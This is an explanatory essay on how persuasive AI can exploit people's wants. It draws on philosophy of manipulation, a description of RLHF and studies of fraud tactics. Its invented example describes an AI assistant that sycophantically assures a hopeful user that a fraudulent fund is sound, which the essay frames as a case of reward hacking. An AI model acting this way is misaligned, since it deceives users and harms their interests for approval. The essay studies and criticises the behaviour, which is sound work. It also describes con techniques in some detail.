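# How persuasive AI might exploit what people want rather than override it

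## What is the difference between exploiting a want and overriding it?

Persuasive AI is software, today mostly chat models, whose messages change what people believe or do. Much of the worry about it concerns its power to override what people want. The philosopher Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, describes a feared "hypersuasion", an influence that people cannot resist and that costs little to deploy at scale. But a persuader can also exploit a want, by finding out what a person already wants and appearing to supply it, so that there is no resistance to overcome. Fraudsters have long done this. A model that developers train on people's approval may come to do it too, even if nobody planned it.

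An invented case shows the difference between exploiting a want and overriding it. Marta has £30,000 in savings, and a fund that lends against holiday flats offers her 11% a year. Her AI assistant has access to the fund's accounts, which show that the fund pays older investors with newer investors' deposits.

Suppose Marta does not want to invest. The assistant keeps messaging her, telling her that the offer closes tonight, that her brother has already invested, and that she is letting her family down. She says no four times. After the fifth message she transfers the money, mostly to make the messages stop, and resents doing so.

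Suppose instead that Marta already likes the fund. She has worked out that 11% would let her retire two years early, and she asks the assistant whether the investment looks sound. It says yes, the returns are strong and she has clearly done her homework. She is delighted, presses the thumbs-up button and transfers the money.

Ten months later the fund collapses. Marta loses the same £30,000 whether the assistant overrode what she wanted by pressuring her or exploited it by being agreeable.

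### The vocabulary of influence

A want is something a person desires at the moment, whether or not it is good for them. An interest is what is good for the person, or what they would choose if they were informed and reflecting calmly. Overriding a want means getting someone to act against it, by force, by threat or by defeating their will. Exploiting a want means gaining someone's belief, approval or action by seeming to satisfy the want while failing or harming their interests. Marta wanted to retire early and to hear that her plan would work, but her interest lay in keeping her savings.

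Writers use related terms such as "persuasion" less consistently. In the broad sense, persuasion is any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a set of Google DeepMind experiments, uses this sense and defines rational persuasion as the part that works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) reserves "persuasion" for this narrower part. The broad sense suits AI better, provided it assumes nothing about motive. *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion simply as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, because a system can do that without anyone intending it.

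Coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative. As Susser and colleagues point out, someone with a gun to their head still understands the situation and decides, but has only one option worth taking. By that strict standard, the assistant that pressured Marta did not coerce her, since she could have closed the app. But it wore her down, which is enough to count as overriding. Deception is causing someone to hold false beliefs, though many authors add that it must be deliberate.

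Most philosophers place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what distinguishes it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on language models, defines influence as any change in an agent's beliefs or behaviour, manipulation as influence through covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how the agent decides, and deception as manipulation through false beliefs.

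### How a chat model learns from preferences

A chat model starts as a program trained to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. At this stage it is fluent but has no particular tendency to be useful. Developers then train it further to be useful, and much of this training uses people's preferences, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The training data consists of comparisons in which the model produces two answers to the same prompt and an evaluator picks the better one. The evaluator may be a paid rater or another AI model, and companies can also collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a typical comparison as a record that output A is preferred to output B for prompt P.

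Developers next train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It assigns each answer a number, r, and the standard formula turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two answers score the same, the predicted chance is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

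Next, in reinforcement learning, the chat model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chat model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which keeps the text from degenerating into odd strings that happen to score well.

The formula has no term for truth, which counts only to the extent that evaluators prefer true answers and can identify them. They often do prefer them, but identifying them is harder. Accuracy, clarity and a pleasant tone all count toward a single score. Gârbacea adds that this score averages over people who disagree. If 60% of evaluators like directness and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct, but Marta needed a caveat. Even well-funded projects collect at most a few hundred thousand judgments to train models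 that serve billions of people.

Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Gârbacea describes models that learn to exploit a reward model's imperfections with answers that score well but satisfy no one. A model is sycophantic when it excessively agrees with, flatters or validates the person it is talking to. The agreeable assistant was sycophantic, and if it had learned in training that hopeful people reward a yes, its answer to Marta was also a small case of reward hacking.

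### Which accounts of manipulation fit the agreeable assistant?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, opens with ten tactics that an imaginary character, Irving, might use on another, Tonya. The pressuring assistant used at least two of them, nagging and guilt. Of the ten, exaggerating the advantages of a choice is closest to what the agreeable assistant did, but the person it was talking to had already made the choice. Philosophers developed most of their theories for cases in which Irving wants X and Tonya wants Y, which leaves open how well those theories apply when both want X.

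On Massimo Renzo's view, which a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses, a manipulator uses the target's capacity to respond to reasons and turns it against the target. This describes Marta's case well. She consciously hoped to retire early, asked a sensible question, and drew a reasonable conclusion from the answer, but the assistant had supplied her premise. Renzo's view works better than the common intuition that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, that intuition covers something like hypnosis, or subliminal advertising as people imagine it. It leaves out Marta's case and, as the same entry observes, guilt trips and nagging. If it is broadened to cover every non-rational influence, it also includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

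On the trickery account, the fault in manipulation lies in the mental states the target ends up with. Noggle (1996) set out an early version in *Manipulative Actions*, on which beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal and manipulation is the attempt to make them fall short of it. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on what matters less. The account fits Marta's case because she ended up with a false belief. It would also apply if the assistant had told her only true things, such as that the fund had never missed a payment and that 11% beats any savings account. Her attention would then have been in the wrong place even though each of her beliefs was true.

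The trickery account has more trouble explaining the pressuring assistant, because Marta knew what was going on and may have believed nothing false. In work from 2025 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Noggle has since proposed that all manipulation induces a mistake. On his view, trickery does this by producing a faulty mental state, and pressure does it by producing akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. If he is right, overriding and exploiting are two ways of getting someone to err. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether pressure works through akrasia. The doubt is understandable, because giving in to someone who will not stop is sometimes sensible.

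Some authors treat pressure as the mark of manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, so the patient takes it without being convinced. The example fits the pressuring assistant in Marta's story but does not fit the agreeable one, which applied no pressure. This doesn't refute the idea, because most of its defenders hold only that pressure is sufficient for manipulation. But anyone who looks for manipulative AI by looking for pushiness will miss the agreeable assistant.

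Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects someone's decision without their awareness or in a way that defeats the assumptions people usually and reasonably rely on. They reject Noggle's account using two cases in which you love martinis but ought not to drink. If friends openly parade martinis in front of you, they tempt you, but the choice remains yours. If other friends secretly arrange for you to come across articles on the calories in alcohol, they have manipulated you, even though you decide better as a result.

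Marta knew that the assistant was advising her, so in one sense the influence was in plain view, but she did not know why it said yes. Their remark about reliable assumptions applies here. People who see a health warning on a cigarette packet assume that health officials want them to smoke less. If it emerged that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to put the warnings there, the influence would have been hidden all along, even though people could see the warnings. The influence on Marta was hidden in the same way, because she assumed that the answer depended on the accounts when it depended on her hopes.

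In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. One of his counterexamples is Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that radical Twitter accounts are trying to provoke her but still comes away resentful. Likewise, a person who has read that chatbots flatter their users could still feel reassured when one flatters them. Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view puts the burden on the victim. If influence stops being manipulation once the target sees through it, then whether manipulation occurred depends on the victim's alertness, and the obvious policy is to educate victims.

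Klenk instead defines manipulation by two conditions. Someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and if they disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it. Klenk first called this careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), he calls it indifference, because the schemers he has in mind plan their schemes carefully. He also replaces the aim with a function. For example, a video site's "watch next" system has the function of holding people's attention, and whether a clip gives anyone a reason to watch it plays no part in why the system offers it.

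Of these accounts, Klenk's best fits the agreeable assistant, whose yes came from a process that selects for approval. But it also fits too many other cases. If the fund had been sound and the assistant had given Marta a correct, well-argued yes, the same process would have produced that answer, so it too might count as manipulative. One reply is that evaluators sometimes prefer an answer because it lays out the reasons, and then revealing reasons does help explain why the model writes that way. How often this happens is an empirical question. Klenk accepts that a great deal of ordinary selling counts as manipulation on his account, and this doesn't trouble him because he does not use the word as a condemnation. His position is consistent, but it leaves open which cases are bad for the person being influenced.

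### Does anyone have to intend it?

A trained model may have nothing that counts as an intention to deceive, which makes several of these accounts hard to apply. Susser and colleagues state that the influence must be hidden intentionally, and Renzo writes of intentional interference. Noggle's early version measures the fault by the influencer's own standards, and it is unclear whether a model has any. Anne Barnhill's variant measures it by the target's self-interest, so it applies whatever the speaker intended. Accounts based on pressure don't require deceit, although their defenders usually picture someone applying pressure on purpose. Klenk's 2021 definition requires an aim but no wish to mislead, and the later one requires only a function.

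The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps those that raise engagement. It could easily settle on features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. We could say that manipulation needs no intent, that the algorithm does not manipulate, that it manipulates only in a looser sense, or that the fault lies with designers who took too little care. Preference training has the same structure, with answers in place of page layouts. Some human cases also suggest that manipulation may not require conscious intent. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, as a manipulator would want, though Joan never consciously intends this.

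Researchers who study deception by AI have mostly proceeded without answering this question. *AI Deception* (2023) counts sycophancy as a kind of deception because it systematically causes false beliefs as a means to something other than the truth, though it calls sycophancy a less clear case than strategic lying. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* distinguishes strategic from non-strategic deception but uses "deception" for both, because it is often impossible to determine from experiments which kind occurred.

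A behavioural standard helps somewhat. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes how Ward and colleagues define a system's beliefs by how it acts. A system believes a proposition if it acts as though it observes the proposition to be true and would act differently if it observed it to be false. If it would act the same either way, nobody can identify a belief from its behaviour. Researchers can test this by changing the system's inputs.

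We could run two such tests on the agreeable assistant. In the first, the accounts are still bad, but Marta sounds doubtful instead of hopeful. If the assistant now warns her about where the payments come from, it could use the accounts all along, and it didn't warn her before because she sounded hopeful. In the second, Marta is still hopeful, but the accounts are healthy. If the assistant says yes to good and bad accounts alike, we can't tell from its answer what it takes the accounts to show. An assistant that misses the problem no matter who asks, or how, is merely incompetent, which is also bad for Marta but is a different fault with a different remedy.

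Exploiting a want, as defined above, therefore doesn't have to be intentional. An answer exploits a want if it gains a person's belief, approval or action by seeming to satisfy that want, and fails the person's interests.

### Wanting, and wanting to want

In a 1971 essay on freedom of the will, Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. His best-known example is an addict who wants the drug and also wants not to be moved by that desire. A dealer who supplies the drug satisfies the first desire but works against the second.

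Part of Marta's case looks like this. She wanted to hear that the fund was sound, but if asked on a calm day, she would probably not want that desire to affect where her savings go. The assistant exploited that desire. The pressuring assistant was cruder and overrode a desire she fully endorsed, which was to keep her money where it was.

Frankfurt's distinction does not cover every case. Marta also wanted to retire early, and there is no reason to think she would disown that want. People endorse many of the wants that others exploit, such as wanting to be loved, to provide for their children, or to get well. The problem in such cases is that what they are offered does not exist. A test based only on what people want to want would allow a false promise of something they want wholeheartedly, so a usable test must also depend on whether the promise is true.

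### Is this not simply good service?

A sceptic will say that decent businesses give people what they want, and that "exploitation" is a label for other people's choices that we disapprove of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a version of this objection from Sarah Skwire, in response to *Phishing for Phools*, George Akerlof and Robert Shiller's book on manipulative marketing. Skwire suggests that the two economists call certain sales practices manipulative because they find the resulting purchases irrational. Well-placed people can then use the charge of manipulation to overrule everyone else. Gârbacea makes a related case about AI, arguing that it is legitimate to prefer either confident answers or answers that spell out the doubts, and that a model that adapts to these preferences respects people's right to set their own.

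Much of this is correct. Someone who asks for encouragement before a marathon and gets it is well served. So is someone who sees the fund's accounts, understands them and still invests because they enjoy a gamble. The philosopher Sarah Buss, who doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy, notes that it typically leaves people to make their own choices, and that some manipulation, as in courtship, is benign or even valuable.

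The objection leaves out the fact that Marta did not get what she wanted. Someone who buys orange squash because of an advertisement at least gets orange squash, but Marta wanted to retire early and got only a sentence that made it seem likely. If she likes short, confident replies, the assistant could have given her a short, confident no. Adapting the style of an answer to the listener is helpful, but when a question has a right answer, adapting the conclusion to the listener's hopes defeats the purpose of asking. Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* goes further and argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards here than those we ordinarily apply to people, so the latitude we allow a salesperson would not automatically extend to an assistant.

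### A working test

Susser and colleagues say that deceived people decide in ways they probably "would not endorse if they had access to all the facts". That suggests testing for exploitation by asking whether the person would still approve of the decision after learning what the speaker knew and how things turned out.

The approval is for how the speaker influenced them, not for the result. Suppose an honest adviser had shown Marta sound accounts and a flood had then destroyed the flats. She would be sorry about the money but might well go back to the same adviser. Now suppose she had followed the agreeable assistant and happened to withdraw her savings, with interest, a month before the collapse. If she then learned that it had the accounts and said nothing about them, she would have good reason to take back her thumbs-up. Akbulut and colleagues similarly distinguish process harm, which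 lies in the manipulation itself, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the manipulation worked and left the person worse off. What the speaker knew bears on the process. The outcome matters because it shows what was at stake, and because it is often what matters most in law. The EU's ban on manipulative AI, for example, applies only where significant harm results or is likely.

The test also gives sensible results in some other cases. A cook usually doesn't mind learning that a guest's praise for a dull dinner was insincere. The martini drinker may well laugh and thank the friends who planted the articles, in which case they manipulated without exploiting. Marta's case fails the test just as badly when she is pressured as when she is flattered. The two versions differ earlier, at the moment of the transfer, when the pressured Marta acts against her wish and the flattered Marta acts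 on it.

For a model, "what the speaker knew" has to mean what information it had and whether its answers change when that information changes, as in the two tests with the accounts. Some people who have lost money keep defending whoever took it because they would otherwise have to admit a humiliating mistake, so the approval that counts is that of someone informed and calm. The test is also slow, and preference training uses quick verdicts like Marta's. She pressed the thumbs-up button within a minute of reading the answer, when she didn't know what was in the accounts or that the fund would fail.

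## How do fraudsters use what their victims want?

Unlike a thief, a fraudster usually needs the victim to answer a call, believe a story and send the money. *The psychology of scams* (2009), written by University of Exeter psychologists for the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK consumer regulator, notes that a scam will not work unless the victim responds in some way. Richard Titus, a researcher at the US Department of Justice, listed what victims tend to contribute. They may make the first contact, give out information about themselves, let a business relationship turn into a personal one, accept the fraudster's version of events, and finally provide access to the money. Shadel and Pak's *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud* (2007) reports this list but doesn't treat the victim's behaviour as the central cause of fraud. The list probably makes more sense as a description of what the fraudster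 has to obtain, and people give most of these things more readily when they expect something they want in return.

### A winning lottery ticket

*Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) describes several cons in enough detail to follow the victim's reasoning. Frank Stajano is a computer security researcher at Cambridge. Paul Wilson co-presented *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series whose presenters tried common British scams on unsuspecting people on hidden camera, then returned the money.

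In the lottery scam, Jess, one of the presenters, strikes up a conversation with a well-off young man in a café. Once he believes he is impressing her, her colleague Alex turns up, playing a Bulgarian builder who knows her. Alex says he has a lottery ticket that has won £2,800, but he can't claim the prize because he would have to show identification and he is in the country illegally. He offers to sell her the ticket for £1,000 in cash.

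If Jess and the young man split the cost, he pays £500 and gets £1,400. He is tempted but hesitates because he doesn't know these people. While Alex is away, Jess phones the National Lottery helpline to check the ticket. With the bonus number, it appears to have won over £100,000, and Alex seems not to know. The young man would now get more than £50,000 for his £500. They each pay half, and Jess lets him keep the ticket to cash later. The ticket is a fake that Wilson made on an inkjet printer after the winning numbers appeared on television.

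The first offer would have nearly tripled the young man's money, and the second would have multiplied it by a hundred. Stajano and Wilson think two stages work better than announcing the larger prize at the start, because the first figure sets the victim's expectations and the second far exceeds them. Outside television, hustlers usually spread this con over days or weeks and add more proof at each meeting.

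Nobody threatens the young man, but he has to be willing to cheat a frightened immigrant, which will make it awkward for him to go to the police afterwards. Wilson concluded from this con that people accept their own ideas more readily than ideas others present to them. Marta, similarly, had worked out for herself that 11% would let her retire two years early.

### Need, greed and distraction

Stajano and Wilson derive seven principles from such cons. Hustlers pose as authorities and disguise people and things. They also distract their victims, rush them, surround them with accomplices who seem to share the risk, draw them into dishonesty, and use their needs and desires.

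Stajano and Wilson originally called their "need and greed" principle the greed principle. They added "need" because it seemed wrong to treat all of a victim's strong desires as morally despicable. Their example is the advance-fee scam, nicknamed "419" after an article of the Nigerian criminal code. An email offers the reader a share of a foreign fortune in return for help moving it abroad, and the scammer then starts asking for fees. A reader who is close to bankruptcy or needs an operation may find such an offer very hard to question, and Stajano and Wilson describe that person as depressed and hopeful rather than greedy.

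Introducing another con on the programme, Wilson told the camera that to con someone, "all you need to know is what they want ...". The hustlers had a plastic box that supposedly topped up London travel cards to £50. It contained little more than a battery and some lights, and they sold it for £200 after secretly swapping the buyer's card for one that already had £50 on it. Unlike honest sellers, fraudsters aren't limited to promising what a product does, so they can promise exactly what their victims want.

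Desire also helps hide the con. Stajano and Wilson argue that "misdirection" is the wrong word for what conjurors do, because an audience looks towards whatever seems most interesting. In a con, that is usually what the victim wants. When the presenters set up a fake recruitment agency, applicants gave them passport numbers, bank details and their mothers' maiden names. One young woman wanted to improve her chances of a job and was so intent on filling in the form accurately that she never wondered whether the agency was real.

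The programme shows how such cons work but not how often they succeed. One applicant at the fake agency, who worked with the police to help fraud victims, refused to write down anything that could compromise her. The producer left her out of the broadcast over Wilson's protests.

Some cons work even when the victim wants very little. In one, a sign on a warehouse door says that the door is broken and gives a number to call. A delivery driver calls it and hands £10,000 worth of televisions to the two men in workmen's clothes who turn up. He wants little more than to finish the delivery, and the hustlers rely on his routine.

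### What fraudsters say on the telephone

Shadel and Pak, who worked for AARP, an American organisation for older people, analysed 128 real sales calls recorded between 1995 and 2003. Investigators had taken over the telephone lines of people who had repeatedly lost money to fraud, answered as if they were the victims, and recorded the callers. The calls covered seven kinds of scam, and Shadel and Pak coded each one for 13 tactics of influence.

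They counted 1,112 uses of these tactics, or almost nine per call. The most common was phantom fixation (249 uses), in which the fraudster offers something that seems real but is unavailable, so that the victim will do almost anything to get it. Scarcity (168) and claims to credibility (121) were next. One caller would not name the prize but said it was enough to make the winner "very secure, probably for the rest of your life". In what the trade calls a recovery room, the caller exploits a want that an earlier fraud created, by offering to get back the victim's lost money for a fee.

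| Type of scam | Calls | Phantom fixation, share of tactics | Fear and intimidation, share of tactics | Commonest tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 13 | 33% | 1% | Phantom fixation |
| Sweepstakes | 20 | 32% | 1% | Phantom fixation |
| Lottery | 20 | 31% | 0% | Phantom fixation |
| Recovery room | 20 | 29% | 0% | Phantom fixation |
| Investment | 20 | 19% | 0% | Credibility |
| Coins | 20 | 16% | 1% | Friendship |
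| Credit card and identity theft | 15 | 1% | 45% | Fear and intimidation |

Investment callers put more effort into seeming credible than into promoting the return, mentioning partnerships with Microsoft or coverage on CNN. Perhaps someone willing to discuss an investment already wants the return and mainly needs a reason to believe in it. Marta was in roughly that position when she asked whether the fund looked sound.

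The callers also fitted their pitches to the person. Police who raided fraudulent call centres found "open sheets", questionnaires that a first caller, the opener, fills in by asking about age, marriage, income, past winnings and who handles the money. The opener then passes the sheet to a second caller, the closer, who makes the pitch. Openers also wrote advice in the margins. One noted that a man would give any winnings to his family and put them towards his business. Another wrote, "Husband died of cancer- ask to donate to cancer society". Questions of this kind account for only 52 of the tactics on the tapes, but a fraudster with a completed sheet doesn't need to ask them again.

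We can tell from these counts what fraudsters do, but not which tactics work, because the person on the other end was an investigator who was never going to pay. The callers also thought they were talking to people who had paid before, so they may have spoken differently than they would to a stranger. Still, people who made their living from these calls presumably had some idea of what brought in money, and in four of the seven kinds of scam they relied most on the phantom.

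### How a strong want narrows attention

In *Out of Control* (1996), the decision theorist Loewenstein suggests why a large enough promise might impair someone's judgement. He uses the term "visceral factors" for states such as hunger, sexual desire, pain, craving and strong emotion. These states feel good or, more often, bad in themselves, and they change how much a person wants other things. At low intensity, people handle them sensibly, for example by leaving work early when tired.

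As a visceral factor grows stronger, it narrows attention in three ways. People focus on whatever would satisfy it and lose interest in other goods. They also focus on the present, but only for the thing they crave. A hungry person becomes impatient for food but is no more impatient than anyone else for money that can't buy food. Finally, people think more about themselves and less about others. Loewenstein describes con men as experts at quickly arousing greed, pity and other emotions that "eclipse deliberation". Because these states fade, whoever profits from them has a reason to insist on an immediate decision.

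Langenderfer and Shimp applied this idea to scams in 2001. According to the Office of Fair Trading's summary, they argued that a person in a strong visceral state is less likely to notice the clues that would give a scam away. Someone with severe arthritis who reads about a miracle cure has more reason than most people to check the claim, but the pain makes checking harder. Langenderfer and Shimp drew on a survey of expert opinion and called their theory tentative. Scam victims in the Office of Fair Trading's questionnaires reported putting more thought into the offers than non-victims did, which doesn't fit easily with the theory.

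If Loewenstein is right, exploiting a want becomes hard to distinguish from overriding it when the want is intense. His main examples are people who knowingly act against their own interests, such as a former heroin user who rushes out to buy the drug knowing it will be a disaster. This is the akrasia that Noggle associates with pressure, but here the pressure comes from the person's own craving. The young man with the lottery ticket was not in that state, because he thought he was getting a bargain. So a phantom could work by giving people a false belief, or by making them want something so much that they act despite their doubts.

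### What victims and scam letters reveal

The Exeter psychologists interviewed 25 people who had lost money to scams and found both patterns. Many had believed in the offer because the paper was good quality, the website looked genuine or the people on the phone were plausible. They had also imagined in detail what the money would do. One hoped to help a disabled son, and another had planned to give up fostering and buy a little house in Scotland. One victim said that a sum like that "gives you dreams, and you don't want them taken from you".

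Others had doubts and paid anyway. One man decided to send £12 towards a supposed prize of about £5,800 "even though I know this is not going to happen". His mistake was to think the offer had any chance of being genuine. At those stakes he would break even if the chance were one in about 480, so even someone who was 99% sure that it was a scam could think the bet worthwhile. A scammer who offers a large enough prize therefore doesn't need to be very convincing.

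Many victims kept the decision from their families, the people most likely to talk them out of it. One woman didn't tell her husband, who would probably have called her a fool, because "I didn't want him sticking his oar in". The psychologists suggest that such people were to some extent hiding the decision from their own more rational selves. This resembles Frankfurt's case of a desire that a person would prefer not to act on.

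Small steps drew people in. One victim would never have responded to a cold call, but had signed up for something and then phoned with questions, and got answers, for two or three months. After paying once, some people sent more so that the first payment would not be wasted.

The psychologists also ran software over 583 scam letters, emails and web pages, and sorted the frequent words into categories. Words inviting the reader to take a small step appeared in 98% of them. Words about the size of the prize, about trust and official institutions, and about scarcity or deadlines each appeared in 97%, and emotional triggers in 93%. These figures are weak evidence of persuasive technique, because a fraudster who asks for money has to explain how to send it, and the psychologists themselves warn against reading a persuasive technique into practical details. Honest advertisers also write about prizes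 and deadlines, and the study had no honest mailings for comparison.

The categories match what the victims described. This could mean that scammers know people's weaknesses, or only that victims remembered whichever techniques scammers used on them. The psychologists accept that the text analysis can't show which explanation is right.

### Where cons override

Some cons depend on fear. Stajano and Wilson describe one in which a man answered an advertisement for a cheap car, came to the house and paid. Two fake policemen burst in to arrest the seller for stealing the car, and told the buyer that he might be guilty too. Wilson, playing one of the officers, ordered him to stay in his seat or face arrest, and drove off with the others, the car and the money. The man sat there for more than 20 minutes. The hustlers exploited his desire for a bargain to get him to the house, then overrode another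 of his wants by frightening him into staying.

Shadel and Pak found something similar in the credit card and identity theft calls, where fear and intimidation made up 45% of the tactics. Some callers warned that identity theft ruins people and offered protection for a fee, which exploits a wish to be safe. Others were simply abusive. One told a woman to shut her mouth and answer yes or no, and said he would have slapped her if she had been in front of him.

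Recent frauds on students show the same mixture. *International Students and Scams* (2025) describes a student who got a text from someone posing as their academic adviser, who claimed to be in an important meeting and urged the student to buy Apple gift cards. Another victim paid a fee after scammers sent photographs of the kind of job the victim wanted.

Fraudsters can therefore use false authority either to override what victims want or to exploit it. A fake policeman gives orders, while an official seal on a prize letter only makes the prize look real. Urgency can also work in both ways, by pressuring victims or by getting them to act before their desire fades. One victim told the Exeter interviewers, "If I'd taken time, I would've thought myself out of it".

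### Who answers an implausible email?

Fraudsters may do best by seeming to offer what people want, yet many have sent emails about Nigerian millions that most readers find comical. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that the absurd story helps the scammer by discouraging replies from people who would never pay. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply takes up a good deal of the scammer's time, and most replies don't lead to payment.

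Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, sets this out as a calculation. Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the scammer's net gain from each of them, and C the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't pay. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

Suppose that each reply costs £20 to pursue and each person who pays brings in £2,000, a net gain of £1,980. The scammer then needs more than 1% of those who reply to pay. A plausible email draws 10,000 replies, and 50 of these people pay, which is 0.5%. The scammer earns £99,000 from them but wastes £199,000 on the rest. An absurd email draws only 500 replies, of which 40 lead to payment. It brings in £79,200, wastes £9,200 and leaves a profit of £70,000. (These numbers are invented, but the formula is Herley's.)

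In Herley's model, a tenfold fall in willing victims' share of the population can cut the number a scammer finds by a factor of a thousand. The drop is so steep because the scammer can then profit only by pursuing people who are almost certain to pay.

Herley says that the absurd email repels "all but the most gullible", but his argument requires only that the people who reply are more likely to pay. They could also be desperate, overconfident or tempted by a long shot. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a blog post about Herley's paper, quotes an account that describes victims of 419 scams as mainly well-educated Westerners, including professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. Herley's paper also explains why an absurd email could be profitable, but does not show that scammers write them for this reason. And not every scammer tries to look implausible.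 *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of scams sent to mobile phones, notes that scammers may prefer American or local numbers because they look more trustworthy.

But if answering replies cost nothing, the plausible email in the invented example would bring in £100,000 and the absurd one £80,000, so the fraudster would earn more by sounding believable and talking to everyone who replied. Herley treats zero cost as a special case and gives spam as an example. Software that can hold the whole conversation, as in romance scams run by AI, brings other frauds closer to zero cost.

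An AI assistant that answers millions of people is already in this position, even though nobody designed it to defraud them. It doesn't need to filter people, because they come to it and often explain what they are hoping for, as people once did to the opener on the phone. Training rewards users' approval, which is also much easier to give than money. Marta lost nothing by giving a thumbs-up, so she had less reason to be careful with it than with her £30,000. But the assistant's users also include people who would have deleted the Nigerian email. If they catch it in a falsehood and mark it down, their ratings discourage such falsehoods.

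## Which motives and traits predict who is defrauded?

The scammer in Herley's model doesn't have to work out who will pay, because the most likely victims identify themselves by replying. Researchers try to work it out by comparing people who have lost money to fraud with people who haven't. They look for differences in motives (what a person wants, such as money or a partner), traits (lasting tendencies, such as impulsiveness or trust), and passing states, such as panic, loneliness or the strain of a divorce.

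For *Mental States*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 Chinese victims of online scams, aged 18 to 25. The victims' main motives were to make money and to avoid wasting time. One said, "I prefer making a little money over doing nothing at all". Some trusted people easily or liked taking risks, and some stuck to their first judgement even when others told them it was a scam. But many students want to earn a little money in their free time, and Wen and colleagues interviewed nobody who had turned a scammer down. Without that comparison group, the study can't show what sets victims apart.

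### Investors who value money

*Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (DeLiema, Shadel and Pak, 2020) compared 214 victims of investment fraud with 813 other American investors reached by dialling random telephone numbers. The victims were older, more often male and more materialistic. They traded stocks more often, and bought more investments through unsolicited calls and emails, television advertisements and "free lunch" seminars. They were less likely to invest on the recommendation of someone they knew. AARP published percentages from what appears to be the same survey, though it counts 814 investors in the comparison group, not 813. The odds ratios in the last column are calculated from those percentages.

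| | Victims | Other investors | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that acquiring money is among life's most important achievements | 60% | 41% | 2.2 |
| Agree that unregulated investments often bring the best returns | 48% | 30% | 2.2 |
| Get at least one investment sales call a month | 58% | 32% | 2.9 |
| Make five or more investment decisions a year | 42% | 11% | 5.9 |

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The odds are 1.5 for 60% and about 0.7 for 41%, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.2. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

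Valuing money is associated with being a victim. But 41% of the ordinary investors valued it in the same way, and how often people traded distinguished victims from ordinary investors much better. People who trade more often have more chances to meet a crooked broker. The two findings may be connected, since people who badly want to be rich have a reason to trade more. The sales calls are harder to interpret. According to the Office of Fair Trading, fraudsters put victims' names on a "suckers list", so some people may get more calls because they have already lost money.

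### Impulsiveness and self-control

In *Predicting susceptibility to cyber-fraud victimhood*, Whitty (2019) surveyed a much larger sample of 11,780 UK adults from a commercial survey panel, all of whom had come across an online scam. Of these, 1,057 (9%) were victims, 329 of them more than once. The participants filled in questionnaires about impulsiveness, addictive tendencies, what they did online, and whether they thought their lives depended on their own actions or on luck.

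Two kinds of impulsiveness predicted who was defrauded: urgency (the tendency to act rashly when upset) and sensation seeking. If two people were alike in everything else Whitty measured, one who scored ten points higher for urgency, on a scale from 12 to 48, had about 1.6 times the odds of being a victim. That would raise an average risk of 9% to roughly 13%. Ten extra points for sensation seeking went with odds about 1.4 times as high, and ten extra points on the 32-point addiction scale with odds 1.9 times as high.

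Several other results were the opposite of what Whitty predicted. Victims tended to be better educated than non-victims and more inclined to plan ahead, and they believed more strongly that they controlled what happened to them. They also looked at consumer-advice sites, such as pages of fraud alerts, more often. Whitty suggests that educated people may be overconfident about spotting scams, and that people who feel in control may not notice when someone else is controlling them. The result for advice sites might mean that the advice is useless, or that some victims, whom Whitty asked to recall their habits in the six months before the scam, were remembering what they read after it.

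Together, these measures left most of the difference between victims and non-victims unexplained. Nagelkerke's R² is a rough measure, from 0 to 1, of how well a model accounts for who belongs to which group. Whitty's model reached 0.098 with personality, age and education, and 0.125 once it included what people did online. Neither personality, age nor education distinguished repeat victims from people who had lost money once.

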